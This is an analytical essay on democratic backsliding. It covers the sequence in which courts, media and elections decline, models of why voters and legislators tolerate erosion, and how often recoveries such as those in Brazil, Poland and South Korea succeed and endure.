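The claim about legislatures mostly holds in the five main cases. Chávez began without a majority, but his assembly dissolved Congress within seven months of his taking office. Maduro is a partial exception. He lost the legislature in 2015 but kept power because the tribunal his party had packed years earlier voided the new legislature's laws. Control of the legislature therefore seems to matter most at the start, before the executive has taken control of the courts. That has not happened in the United States, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 will be a good test. Trump's first term is only a partial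 guide, since Republicans lost the House in 2018 but kept the Senate, which *The Anatomy of Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman 2021) describes as compliant.

### What falls first

The largest test of the sequence is *Institutional Order in Episodes of Autocratization* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2022), which covers all 69 completed declines that began in democracies between 1900 and 2021. It uses 31 of V-Dem's expert ratings of how far the government can be held to account, sorted into three groups by who can do so: other state institutions, such as courts and the legislature; the media and civil society; and voters, through elections.

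The method comes from evolutionary biology. It compares two ratings at a time, each on a scale from 0 to 4, at every distinct stage of a country's decline. If, for example, the rating for the right to vote is higher than the rating for court independence at more than half the stages, the method places the decline of the courts first. Repeating this for all 465 pairs puts the 31 ratings in order from earliest to latest decline.

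On average, the checks exercised by other state institutions declined first, followed by the media and civil society, and then elections. The right to vote and the existence of multiparty elections were the last to decline. Following the political scientist Juan Linz's classic account of how democracies break down, Sato and colleagues had predicted that the media and civil society would decline first. A revised version, *How Autocratization Unfolds* (Sato, Lundstedt and colleagues 2025), covers 63 declines up to 2022 and finds the same order.

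In countries with long democratic experience, freedom of expression and civil society tended to decline earlier in the sequence than elsewhere, perhaps because courts and election bodies in those democracies were harder to attack. The United States partly fits this pattern. Its score for freedom of expression fell steeply while its score for judicial constraints barely moved, but its score for Congress fell further than either.

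Decline followed much the same order in democracies that broke down and in those that survived. The main difference was that legislative oversight and the independence of the election body declined earlier where democracy broke down. Only seven of the 69 democracies survived, so this difference is based on a small group.

The method compares levels, not dates of change, so a court that was already weak before the decline began can look like an early loss. Sato and colleagues found that starting levels differed little between earlier and recent declines, but the problem could still arise within each period.

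*The would-be autocrats' toolkit*, a review by van Lit and van Ham (2025), cites two other studies that found a different order, in which civil society and the media usually came first. In all the studies, the decline starts outside elections.

Van Lit and van Ham's toolkit catalogues more than 400 measures, taken from published case studies of governments that have eroded their own democracies since 1990. They include a measure only if a country specialist judged that it had contributed to the decline, so the list depends on what specialists noticed. They sort the measures into seven types: evasion, manipulation, infiltration, duplication, restriction, prohibition and delegitimation. Packing a court and packing an election commission both count as infiltration. Van Lit and van Ham think leaders choose among the types according to circumstances, which would explain why researchers keep finding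 different sequences.

V-Dem's figures for 2025 show which declines are most common among the 44 countries it classes as autocratizing:

| What has become worse | Countries (of 44) |
|---|---|
| Government censorship of the media | 32 |
| Repression of civil society organizations | 30 |
| Autonomy of the election body | 25 |
| Investigation of the executive by the legislature | 20 |
| Oversight of the executive by the legislature | 19 |

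Repression of civil society is rising fastest. A year earlier it had worsened in 22 of the 45 countries then on the list.

These counts measure how widespread each decline is, not when it began, so they do not establish that the media come first. They also cover coups and countries that were already autocracies. V-Dem counts only falls of at least half a point, so a legislature that never questioned the government may have too little left to lose to be counted.

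Nord and colleagues' list of the 20 most common declines includes no rating of court independence. Many of the 44 countries probably had weak courts already. Hungary, Poland and Turkey had constitutional courts that could annul a government's main laws, and Turkey's court had come close to shutting down the ruling party, so governments there had more reason than most to start with the judges. The five main cases may therefore make the capture of courts look more typical than it is.

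### Speed

The American decline was faster than those in Hungary, Turkey, Serbia and India. A fall of the same size took eight years under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India. The slower declines have gone further in total. By 2025, Hungary had lost 0.45 points on the Liberal Democracy Index and Serbia and India had each lost 0.31, compared with 0.22 in the United States.

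The choice of tools explains some of the difference in speed between the United States and Hungary. A president can sign an executive order in a day, while Fidesz had to pass a constitution and dozens of cardinal laws. Executive orders are also easier to undo, because the next president can revoke them, whereas some of Orbán's appointees still hold office after his defeat. Other American changes, such as the Supreme Court's ruling on dismissals and the loss of federal staff, will last longer.

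PiS captured Poland's constitutional court faster than Fidesz captured Hungary's, although it had a much smaller majority. Fidesz could change any rule that stood in its way, but PiS lacked the votes to do that, so it refused to publish rulings and seated judges in places that were already filled. Breaking the rules was quicker, but it left the Polish court's membership in dispute a decade later.

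### El Salvador, where the president did not need small steps

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in 2019 without a majority in the legislature, and the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court blocked some of his pandemic measures. In February 2021 his party won two thirds of the seats. On 1 May, its first day in session, the new legislature dismissed all five judges of the chamber and the attorney general and replaced them. That September the new judges ruled that a president could serve a second consecutive term, despite the constitution's ban on immediate re-election.

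Bukele won that second term in 2024 with about 85 percent of the vote. Until January 2025, constitutional amendments needed the approval of two successive legislatures. That month the legislature changed the rule so that three quarters of a single legislature could approve them. On 31 July it used the new procedure to abolish presidential term limits, lengthen the term from five years to six and end the second round of voting.

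The timing strongly supports Haggard and Kaufman's claim about the legislature, since Bukele's party replaced the constitutional court on the first day it had the votes. This fits their third step less well, because replacing a whole court in one sitting is neither gradual nor ambiguous. Bukele was popular enough not to need to hide it, and his later mass arrests of suspected gang members made him more popular. Leaders may move in small steps mainly when they fear losing their majority.

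### Peru, where the legislature eroded the checks

Peru's constitution lets Congress remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity" but does not define the phrase. Congress used this power against Martín Vizcarra in 2020, Pedro Castillo in 2022 and Dina Boluarte in 2025. Castillo's removal also stopped a self-coup, since he had tried to dissolve Congress and rule by decree a few hours earlier. Nord and colleagues count seven presidents since the decline began, only one of whom was elected president.

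With presidents this weak, Congress itself moved against the other institutions. In May 2022 it chose six of the seven judges of the Constitutional Tribunal. In March 2024 it disqualified two members of the board that appoints judges and prosecutors. Many members of that Congress were under criminal investigation, which gave them a personal interest in who ran the courts.

Peru is therefore a case of democratic backsliding but not of executive aggrandizement, and some scholars call it legislative authoritarianism. Elite collusion is the closest match among the four pathways. In Guatemala, a loose coalition of politicians with no dominant leader weakened the checks, largely to protect its members from corruption cases.

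V-Dem records a fall of 0.20 points for Peru since 2020, almost the same as the American fall. In Peru the legislature kept removing presidents, while in the United States Congress let a president take over its powers. The size of a fall on the index does not show which branch caused it.

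## Why voters, legislators and judges let it happen

Most of the leaders in these cases needed others to go along with them. Hungarians re-elected Orbán three times after he began removing checks, and Chávez and Erdoğan kept winning national votes for years. Legislators passed the laws and judges upheld them.

Voters matter more than they used to because most democratic breakdowns now come from elected leaders, who, unlike coup-makers, need voters' support. In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik (2019) examined the 197 cases between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House, a US organization that rates political rights, downgraded a country it had classed as free or partly free. He attributes 88 of them to an elected executive and 46 to a coup. Since the 2000s, elected executives have caused about four in five democratic breakdowns.

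Milan Svolik, a political scientist at Yale, argues that voters put up with backsliding even though they had time to notice it and cared about democracy. Orbán had governed Hungary for two terms, with the opposition and the press criticizing him throughout, before Freedom House stopped rating the country free in 2019. In the 2000s, between 70 and 90 percent of Venezuelans agreed with statements such as that democracy was the best system despite its problems.

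His own explanation is that voters can't choose democracy separately from a candidate's other policies. Venezuelans who wanted more redistribution could vote for Chávez and accept his attacks on the courts, or vote for an opposition whose economic policies they disliked. The more a country's parties differ, the more voters give up by punishing their own side for undermining democracy.

Svolik cites a March 1966 survey that asked Argentines whether the government should ban the Peronists, a party of workers and the poor, from elections. Educated people usually express the strongest support for democracy, but in this survey they were the least opposed to the ban. They also had the most to lose from Peronist economic policy.

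### What a violation costs a candidate

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, turned this argument into a model. With a single policy issue, a voter's payoff from a candidate is

−a(x − c)² − dM

Here x is the policy the voter wants, c is the candidate's policy, and a is how much the voter cares about the difference. M is 1 if the candidate has taken an undemocratic position and 0 if not, and d is how much the voter minds. Voters within a band of width d/(aD) centered on the midpoint between two candidates will always choose the more democratic one, where D is the distance between the candidates' policies. Doubling that distance halves the band, even though voters value democracy as much as before.

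They tested the model in August and September 2018 on 1,691 American voters. Each respondent made 16 choices between two invented candidates for a state legislature, with randomly assigned parties, policies, ages and professions. In seven of the choices, one candidate had also taken an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party. The descriptions were neutral, so respondents had to decide for themselves whether anything was wrong.

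An undemocratic position cut a candidate's average vote share from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. But many of the random pairings were unrealistic, such as contests between candidates with identical policies. The penalty shrank as Graham and Svolik dropped these:

| Contests included | Votes lost (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.7 | 10.0 to 13.5 |
| Only a Democrat against a Republican | 10.4 | 8.1 to 12.7 |
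| Also, the two have different policies | 7.3 | 4.3 to 10.4 |
| Also, the Republican is to the right of the Democrat on both policies | 3.5 | −2.6 to 9.5 |

The last figure is the most widely quoted but the least certain, since its interval includes both no penalty and one nearly as large as the overall average. The result for party loyalty is more certain. When their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position, 13.1 percent of respondents who would otherwise have supported that candidate switched to the other party.

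Among the undemocratic positions, candidates lost the most support, 16.1 points, for wanting to prosecute journalists. They lost only 10.5 points for saying that a governor should rule by executive order if the legislature did not cooperate, the position closest to executive aggrandizement. Extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes hurt candidates more than any of the undemocratic positions.

Because invented candidates could not show how people vote in real elections, Graham and Svolik also studied one in Montana. The day before a special election for the US House in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Most Montanans vote by absentee ballot, and about 94 percent of the absentee ballots in the 87 precincts studied had already arrived. Compared with November 2016, the Republican share fell by 3.6 points more among people who voted on election day than among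 absentee voters. Their estimates imply that Gianforte lost about 8 points in evenly divided precincts and none where Republicans had won about three quarters of the vote.

Gianforte still won. The Montana result supports the claim about partisanship better than the claim about democracy, because voters may have been punishing Gianforte for violence rather than for attacking the press.

### Voters in other countries

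Svolik ran similar experiments in Turkey and Venezuela. Across these countries and the United States, candidates who took an undemocratic position lost up to 35 percent of the vote, and moderates punished them most. In Venezuela in 2016, he asked respondents to choose between a left-wing candidate who would keep the biased electoral commission and a right-wing candidate who would appoint an independent one. A narrow majority chose the right-wing candidate, but most left-wing respondents did not.

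Voters in Istanbul punished the ruling party in 2019 after the election board annulled the opposition's victory in the March mayoral election. The same candidates ran again in June. According to *Voting Against Autocracy* (Svolik 2023), about half of the shift against the ruling party came from people who switched sides, and the rest from changes in who turned out. The people who punished the party most were fairly young and had not finished college. Better-educated opponents of Erdoğan had mostly left his party long before, so they had no support to withdraw.

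People also disagree about what counts as a violation. *Democracy I Like*, a study of Germany and Poland, found that respondents differed mainly in how much they supported liberal democracy, and that these differences explained much of the variation in their reactions to undemocratic acts. In Poland, people dissatisfied with their democracy were the most willing to punish the government.

Huang, Lovett and Helmke found that American respondents were less willing to sacrifice democracy for party and policy when several races appeared on the ballot, as they do in most US elections. Experiments with a single race, such as Graham and Svolik's, may therefore overstate voters' tolerance of undemocratic candidates.

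### Why small steps succeed

Suppose a voter gains 3 points from having the incumbent's policies rather than the rival's, and loses 1 point for each of the country's five checks on executive power that is removed. If the incumbent proposed removing all five at once, the voter would get 3 − 5 = −2 points by keeping him and 0 by voting him out, so he would lose this voter's support.

Now suppose he proposes to remove one check at each of five elections, and that a lost check stays lost whoever wins.

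| Election | Points if the voter keeps him | Points if the voter removes him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | −1 | −3 |
| 5 | −2 | −4 |

Keeping him is better by 2 points at each election, because the voter gains 3 and risks only 1 new point. After keeping him five times, the voter ends up with −2, an outcome that would have led the voter to reject him at the start.

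This works only because past losses do not count at each new choice. If the voter expected the rival to restore every lost check, removing the leader would be worth 0 at every election, and the voter would remove the leader at the fourth. If the voter expected the rival to restore only half of them, keeping and removing the leader would not be equally good until the fifth. Poland's experience since 2023 suggests that even half may be optimistic. Past losses can also stop counting because people get used to them. Svolik assumes that Istanbul's voters had taken the ruling party's earlier abuses into account by March 2019, so only the annulment was new.

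A voter who knows that all five steps are coming would compare the value of removing the leader now with the −2 at the end. Removal is worth 0 at the first election and −1 at the second, so the voter would remove the leader at either one. At the third election removal is worth −2, so the voter has no reason to prefer either choice. At the fourth it is worth −3, so even this voter would keep the leader.

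Few voters can be sure what is coming, though. Suppose a voter ends up with 2 points if the leader stops after one step, and with −1 if he proposes another and the voter removes him. If p is the chance of another step, keeping him at the first election is worth 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. This is positive when p is below two thirds, so a voter who thinks the odds are even will sensibly wait. Organized defenders of democracy also hesitate. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that they prepare for obvious threats such as violent takeovers, and often disagree about whether legal-looking changes are a threat.

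In *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, Yeung (2025) tested how people respond to a series of steps, using a January 2024 survey of 4,234 American adults. Each respondent read about a fictional governor who shared their policy views and, unless the respondent was an independent, their party. The governor took six actions, three months apart, and after each one respondents said whether they would vote to remove the governor in a recall election. For some respondents, the actions became steadily worse, ending with a proposal to abolish the state's bipartisan election commission. Others read about the same actions in reverse order, and a comparison group read about controversial but democratic actions, such as vetoing a bill.

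Starting with milder actions delayed votes for recall. After the mildest action, 30 percent of respondents voted for recall, compared with 52 percent after the worst. But by the sixth action, only 18 to 19 percent had never voted for recall, whatever the order of the actions, while 40 percent of the comparison group never had.

These results are evidence against the assumption that voters ignore past losses. Of the 497 people who voted to keep the governor after the worst action, a third voted for recall after the next one, which was milder. Someone who judged each action separately would have had little reason to do that. Still, an earlier group of respondents had rated all six actions between 50 and 68 on a scale from 0 to 100, so some people may have thought the later action was worse. The experiment also made it easy to oppose the governor, because respondents did not have to vote for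 an opponent and nothing the governor did made the next recall harder to win.

### Two models of acting too late

*Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) explains the model in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2019), in which voters value democracy only because it lets them replace a leader who suits them badly. Each time the leader undermines democracy, he becomes more likely to stay in office even if voters turn against him, and this advantage never shrinks.

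The quality of the opposition varies by chance, so voters may face an extremist challenger now but a good one later. Removing the leader now would mean worse policy in the short term, so they are tempted to wait for a better challenger. By the time one appears, the leader may be able to stay in office even if he loses the election. He might, for example, have a 60 percent chance of doing so.

Luo and Przeworski find two ways in which democracy erodes. In the first, which they call populism, voters like the leader so much that they knowingly accept the damage. In the second, polarization, voters oppose him whoever the challenger is, so he can stay in power only by undermining democracy. Venezuela went through something like both, first under a popular Chávez and then under an unpopular Maduro. Democracy is safest when voters neither strongly like nor strongly dislike the politicians on either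 side.

Voters in that model can see what the leader is doing, but in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg 2025) they see the reform without knowing the reason for it. The leader may be an ideologue, who wants new powers only to carry out a policy, or a closet autocrat, who wants the powers for their own sake. Both propose the same kind of reform, such as a change in how the government appoints judges.

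Let R be the size of the reform, from 0 to 1, b the amount of policy change the voter wants, and q the chance that the leader is a closet autocrat. A larger reform allows a larger change in policy, and both types of leader use all of it. With the payoffs that Grillo and colleagues give, keeping the leader is worth −(R − b)² − qR², and replacing him with a challenger who changes nothing is worth −b². The voter therefore accepts any reform up to

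R = 2b/(1 + q)

A voter who wants a change of 0.4 and sees a 10 percent risk will accept a reform of up to 0.73. At a 50 percent risk, the limit falls to 0.53. In one of the model's equilibria, both types propose the largest reform that voters will accept, so voters can't tell from the proposal which type they have. Turkey's 2010 referendum, which many liberals supported, looked like this kind of reform.

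Backsliding can happen even when voters care a great deal about democracy. Caution also has a drawback, because suspicious voters will reject reforms that an honest ideologue would have used the way those voters wanted.

Svolik's account and this one differ on whether voters recognize a violation. Most respondents in the American experiment recognized violations, and Svolik found that Turks did too. That evidence favours his account, but the experiments described each violation in a plain sentence, whereas Turkish voters in 2010 had to judge 26 amendments at once.

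### Fear that the other side will do it first

People may also break the rules because they expect their opponents to. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023) surveyed 1,973 American partisans and found that they were more willing to subvert democratic norms the more they believed the other party was willing to. In two further experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 people, showing partisans that their opponents were more committed to those norms than they had thought made them more committed themselves and less willing to vote for candidates who broke the norms.

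These experiments show that fear has an effect separate from policy. The information did not change what either party would do about taxes or immigration, so voters who tolerated undemocratic behavior only to get the policies they wanted would have had no reason to respond to it. But such reassurance works only where the fear is exaggerated. After the 2002 coup, Chávez's supporters had good reason to think that some of his opponents would remove him by force.

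### Voters or leaders

Vanderbilt political scientist Larry Bartels has produced evidence both for blaming voters and for blaming leaders. In the Niskanen Center's *Why Do Americans Accept Democratic Backsliding?*, he discusses his 2020 study, which found that many Republican voters were prepared to accept undemocratic measures. He traced this to ethnic antagonism rather than to support for Trump.

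Larry Bartels's *Democracy Erodes from the Top* (2023) blames leaders for democratic erosion in Europe. Using surveys from the early 2000s onwards, he found that Europeans' views on immigration, the EU and their own democracies had changed much less than talk of a populist wave implied. He argues that conservative parties in Hungary and Poland won ordinary elections and then used power in ways they had not campaigned on.

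Other comparisons support him. *Misunderstanding Democratic Backsliding* (2024) examined twelve countries to test the claim that voters turn against democracy because it fails to deliver economic benefits. The claim explained some cases partly and others hardly at all. A Carnegie Endowment analysis treats polarization and economic discontent more as conditions that make backsliding easier than as its main causes.

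If voters were driving backsliding, their attitudes should have shifted before their leaders acted, but Bartels's surveys show little sign of that. His evidence is about how backsliding starts, though, and does not explain why Hungarians re-elected Orbán in 2014, when they could see what he had done. Experiments on voters are better evidence about that later stage, when a leader with his own plans finds out how much his supporters will tolerate.

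Hungary's 2026 election fits the idea that voters weigh democracy against policy. Graham and Svolik's model would predict that voters change sides more readily when they give up less on policy, and Péter Magyar's centre-right views reduced what Fidesz voters had to give up. But those voters were also angry about prices and corruption, so it is hard to tell how much this trade-off influenced them.

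### Why legislators go along

A leader's own party in the legislature can usually stop him, but it rarely tries, partly because its members want to protect their careers. Persuasion's *Telltale Signs of Democratic Backsliding* describes how a dominant ruling party becomes a rubber stamp while the opposition breaks into small parties. A member who leaves the ruling party in such a legislature has no other party that can advance his career.

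Grillo and colleagues review a model in which members of the leader's party face the same choice as Svolik's voters. Removing the leader protects democracy but may hand the next election to the other side, and the more popular the leader, the more the members stand to lose. In another model they review, legislators who disagree with the leader today let the leader's powers grow because they may want a strong executive in a future emergency, and each extension makes the next one harder to refuse.

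In the United States, the threat to legislators who break with their party comes largely from primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Graham and Svolik's respondents punished undemocratic candidates slightly more when both candidates came from the same party (13.3 points) than when they came from different parties (10.4 points). But Democrats punished undemocratic Republicans most, and most states do not let Democrats vote in Republican primaries. Ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump in January 2021. Four of them retired and four lost their next primary, so only two returned to the House after the 2022 election.

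Legislators may also comply because they agree with the leader, and their votes alone don't show whether they acted from agreement or fear. When South Korean President Yoon declared martial law in 2024, 18 members of his own party, who had backed his government until then, voted with the opposition within hours. They had the same careers to protect as before, but now they had a single, unmistakable act to judge. This suggests that legislators' loyalty depends partly on leaders never presenting them with such a clear choice.

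### Why judges go along

Judges may side with a leader because he chose them, because he controls their promotion, or because they are afraid. The best way to tell is to check whether the same judges changed their rulings or new judges took their place.

In Hungary and Poland, the top courts stopped resisting mainly because their judges were replaced, so it would be unfair to say that the earlier judges let backsliding happen. Hungary's Constitutional Court was still striking down important laws in early 2013, shortly before judges chosen by Fidesz became dominant. In Poland, ten of the 12 judges who ruled on the government's statute in March 2016 voted against it, and PiS had chosen the two who dissented. The Tribunal began to side with the government as the older judges' terms ended and PiS's judges took over.

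Turkey's Constitutional Court seems to have acted more out of fear. It stopped reviewing emergency decrees three months after police arrested two of its members, and most of the remaining judges had been on the court since before the coup attempt. Some may have thought the emergency justified the decision, but they had also just seen thousands of lower-court judges lose their jobs.

Ordinary judges are easier to pressure through their careers, and governments used Turkey's judicial council and Poland's Disciplinary Chamber to do this. But some Polish judges, supported by the EU's Court of Justice, kept questioning new appointments even after the chamber had suspended colleagues for doing so.

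US Supreme Court justices serve for life, so a president can do little to threaten them. Trump's appointments gave him three justices who shared some of his legal views but did not simply obey him. All three voted to let him dismiss members of independent agencies, a position that conservative lawyers had held for decades, but two of them had voted against his tariffs four months earlier.

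## How often backsliding is stopped or reversed

Voters, legislators and judges sometimes resist executive aggrandizement, and a substantial share of democratic declines end in recovery. The size of that share depends on which declines are counted and how long a recovery has to last.

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) counts every U-turn since 1900. A U-turn is a substantial fall in a country's democracy score followed by a substantial rise that begins within five years of the end of the fall. The fall and rise must also be connected by something people did, such as organizing against the government in an election. Ghana does not qualify because Jerry Rawlings took power in a coup at the end of 1981, and his regime had ruled almost unopposed for a decade by the time the country began to democratize in 1992.

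According to the updated version published in 2025, there were 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023, in which a country's democracy declined and then improved. U-turns followed 52 percent of declines over the whole period and 73 percent of those in the last 30 years. Nine in ten restored democracy to at least roughly its earlier level.

These figures are less encouraging for democracies than they look, because an autocracy that becomes harsher and then relaxes again also counts as a U-turn. Only 44 of the 98 episodes in the 2024 version began in democracies. Democracy broke down before the recovery in 39 of them, although nearly all of those 39 became democracies again.

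Over the last 30 years, according to a V-Dem Institute policy brief, 42 percent of declines that began in democracies led to a breakdown and then a U-turn. These cases made up 54 percent of all the breakdowns, which implies that about 78 percent of the declining democracies broke down. Even if all the others recovered, the total recovery rate would be about 64 percent, not 73 percent.

V-Dem identifies U-turns with its Electoral Democracy Index, which covers elections and related freedoms but not the courts or the legislature. A country can therefore complete a U-turn while its constitutional court is still packed. V-Dem counts Poland as a U-turn although two camps claim to lead its Constitutional Tribunal.

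### How long recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, used V-Dem's data to test whether recoveries endure. They took the 68 U-turns up to 2022 that had returned a country to about its previous level of democracy, and dropped 38 that ended in something other than democracy. They called a recovery enduring if the country's score fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. About 82 percent of the recoveries before 1994 passed this test, but only about 10 percent of the later ones did. The two later recoveries that passed were in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

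The accepted manuscript gives 19 recoveries before 1994 and 21 after, but its percentages fit 11 and 19, which also add up to the 30 cases left after the exclusions. Five of the later recoveries ended in 2022, too recently to judge whether they lasted. Without them, two of 14 lasted, or two of 16 if the figure of 21 is right, so the conclusion holds either way.

A more serious problem is that the sample leaves out J-turns, V-Dem's term for cases where a country ends up well above its old level of democracy. These may include some of the most durable recoveries.

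Both studies can be right. Suppose a country's score falls from 0.70 to 0.45, climbs back to 0.68, and slips to 0.61 three years later. V-Dem would record a U-turn that restored democracy but no new decline, because its rules require a total change of at least 0.1. Bianchi and colleagues would record a failed recovery, because the 0.07 drop is more than they allow.

The comparison with the years before 1994 is also less alarming than it seems, because the older U-turns include the Netherlands after the German occupation and Argentina after military rule. Bianchi and colleagues themselves stress that recovering from an elected leader's concentration of power is a different task.

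Recent recoveries are said to fail for three reasons. The old government's appointees stay in place and obstruct reform, as in Poland. The new government comes to like the powers it has inherited. Foreign governments now spend less money on promoting democracy and apply less pressure for it.

In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena defeated President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 with a broad coalition and a promise to limit the presidency. Rajapaksa's loyalists remained throughout the state, and the coalition split. In 2018 Sirisena dismissed his prime minister and tried to replace him with Rajapaksa. Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency in 2019.

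A recovery that fails the five-year test may still be followed by a better one, as happened in Sri Lanka. Mass protests drove Gotabaya Rajapaksa out in 2022, and in 2024 voters elected a president from outside the traditional parties. Nord and colleagues report in *Democracy Report 2026* that the country's democracy score is now the highest in its history.

### The ten U-turns under way

The same report lists ten U-turns in progress at the end of 2025, compared with 44 countries in decline. The gains below are changes in Liberal Democracy Index scores from each country's low point to 2025.

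| Country | Recovery measured from | Gain | Did democracy break down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 2022 | 0.23 | No |
| Guatemala | 2023 | 0.19 | No |
| Brazil | 2022 | 0.16 | No |
| Lesotho | 2017 | 0.14 | No |
| Botswana | 2023 | 0.08 | No |
| Mauritius | 2023 | 0.29 | Yes, then restored |
| Bolivia | 2020 | 0.14 | Yes, then restored |
| Zambia | 2019 | 0.07 | Yes, then restored, now slipping |
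| Benin | 2021 | 0.05 | Yes, not restored |
| Thailand | 2017 | 0.21 | Already an autocracy |

Three other countries dropped off the list in this edition. Tunisia's U-turn had been only technical. President Saied held elections again after closing parliament, but most parties boycotted them. In Ecuador and the Maldives, new presidents began to undo the gains.

The 2024 study of U-turns opens with Zambia. The country's democracy score began falling in 2011 under the Patriotic Front, and by 2013 V-Dem classed it as an electoral autocracy. Hakainde Hichilema, whom President Edgar Lungu's government had once jailed on a treason charge, beat Lungu in the 2021 election. Zambia was a democracy again by 2022, and the new government made it legal to criticize the president.

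Zambia's reforms then stalled while the economy stayed weak. According to Bianchi and colleagues, Hichilema's government stopped opposition parties from organizing and passed a cybercrime law so intrusive that the US embassy warned Americans in the country about it. In 2025, V-Dem again classified Zambia as an electoral autocracy, just below the threshold for an electoral democracy.

Zambia remains among the ten recoveries because V-Dem records a breakdown only after a country has held a national election as an autocracy, which Zambia had not done by the end of 2025. The rule keeps a brief decline from counting as a breakdown, but it also means that the ten include a recovery that is already failing.

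### Brazil

Brazil's democratic decline began with the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff in 2016 and sped up after voters elected Jair Bolsonaro, a former army officer, in 2018. Bolsonaro attacked the press, the courts and the voting machines, and put generals in charge of the defence and health ministries. But he never had a disciplined majority in Congress and could appoint only two of the Supreme Court's 11 justices in one term, so the institutions that could stop him were still working when he lost re-election.

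In October 2022 Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, backed by nine parties, beat Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, by less than two points. Bolsonaro's party asked the electoral court to throw out the votes from older machines, and the court refused and fined the party's alliance. On 8 January 2023 his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. The electoral court later barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup. The former heads of the army and air force testified that they had refused to take part.

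The prosecutions have drawn fair criticism. One objection is that Alexandre de Moraes, the justice who led the case, was an intended victim of the alleged plot. Bianchi and colleagues argue that pursuing senior officers worsened relations between civilians and the military and did little to reduce polarization.

Flávio Bolsonaro, the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, narrowly lost Brazil's 2026 presidential election. He led the first round on 4 October with about 47 percent to Lula's 45, but Lula won the runoff on 25 October by 51.79 percent to 48.21, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026).

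Flávio Bolsonaro called for Brazil's election to be annulled. Officials had extended voting by two hours at the last minute, and some polling places were in chaos that evening, according to PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026). Kassio Nunes Marques, the president of the electoral court, replied that the extension had not changed the result. Flávio's father, Jair Bolsonaro, had appointed Nunes Marques to the Supreme Court, according to MercoPress' *A judge appointed by Jair Bolsonaro rejects his son's case* (2026).

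Within a day of the result, Flávio Bolsonaro dropped his demand to annul the election and planned to sue Lula for abuse of power instead (Political Wire's *Bolsonaro Drops Bid to Annul Brazil Election* (2026)). In November another Supreme Court justice, Gilmar Mendes, dismissed the remaining fraud claims, citing audits in every state and 179 observers from the Organization of American States (The Rio Times' *Brazil Justice Rejects Election Fraud Claims* (2026)). A lawsuit is a much milder response to defeat than the riot of 2023. Still, a shift of less than two points would have elected a candidate who refused to accept defeat.

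### South Korea

South Korean legislators had to push past soldiers and police to vote down President Yoon's martial law in December 2024. The Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025, and his rival Lee Jae Myung won the early election. Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, reports that Yoon's seven-year sentence, partly for bypassing his cabinet and using his guards to resist arrest, became final in July 2026. He has appealed against a separate life sentence for insurrection.

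South Korea also went through a slow decline, which Bianchi and colleagues date from 2008 to 2017, including the recovery, and attribute to executive encroachment. The country responded to martial law in one night, but it took years to respond to this gradual decline, which ended only after a corruption scandal set off mass protests and parliament impeached President Park Geun-hye.

Gradual backsliding is harder to resist than an open power grab largely because opponents struggle to coordinate. Resisting a president alone is risky, so people wait until they expect others to join them. When a government changes the rules for appointing prosecutors, each opponent may be alarmed but doubt that others will act now. When South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television, people learned of it at the same time and knew that others had too.

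Yoon seems to have tried to make the signal less clear. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 for ordering drone flights over Pyongyang in October 2024 (Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026)). The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reports that the aim was to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. If the North had struck back, legislators would have been voting on martial law during a real security crisis. Turkey's opposition parties faced such a crisis in 2016 and at first supported the government.

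Even a clear signal that a leader is seizing power is not enough to stop him. Most of the self-coup attempts that Chin and Wright counted succeeded. In South Korea, Yoon's opponents held a majority in the Assembly, and the constitution requires a president to lift martial law when a majority of all members demand it. Pedro Castillo of Peru also faced a hostile Congress, and he was removed within hours of his attempt. In Tunisia, Saied used the army to keep legislators out of their building, and many citizens welcomed the closure of parliament.

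### What helps

Most reversals have come through elections. Voters removed the government in six of V-Dem's ten U-turns (Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Mauritius, Poland and Zambia), and in April 2026 Hungarians voted out a government that had held power for 16 years. But a list of recoveries leaves out elections that did not bring change. Turkey's opposition lost in 2023. An election can end backsliding only while the government cannot ignore the result, and Venezuela's opposition did not take office after almost certainly winning in 2024.

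Uniting the opposition has a mixed record, though it is a popular strategy. Brazil's runoff system rewards a broad alliance, but Poland's opposition parties won on three separate lists because proportional representation let them combine their seats after the election. Hungary's six-party alliance lost badly in 2022. Unity matters most where votes for losing candidates are wasted, and even there the candidate has to appeal to people who used to vote for the government. Broad coalitions also tend to fall apart in office, as Sirisena's did in Sri Lanka.

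The average U-turn comes about five years after the decline begins. This may be because early resistance works, or because weak leaders fall sooner whatever their opponents do. Early resistance can also backfire, as in Venezuela, where the 2002 coup and the 2005 election boycott both left Chávez stronger.

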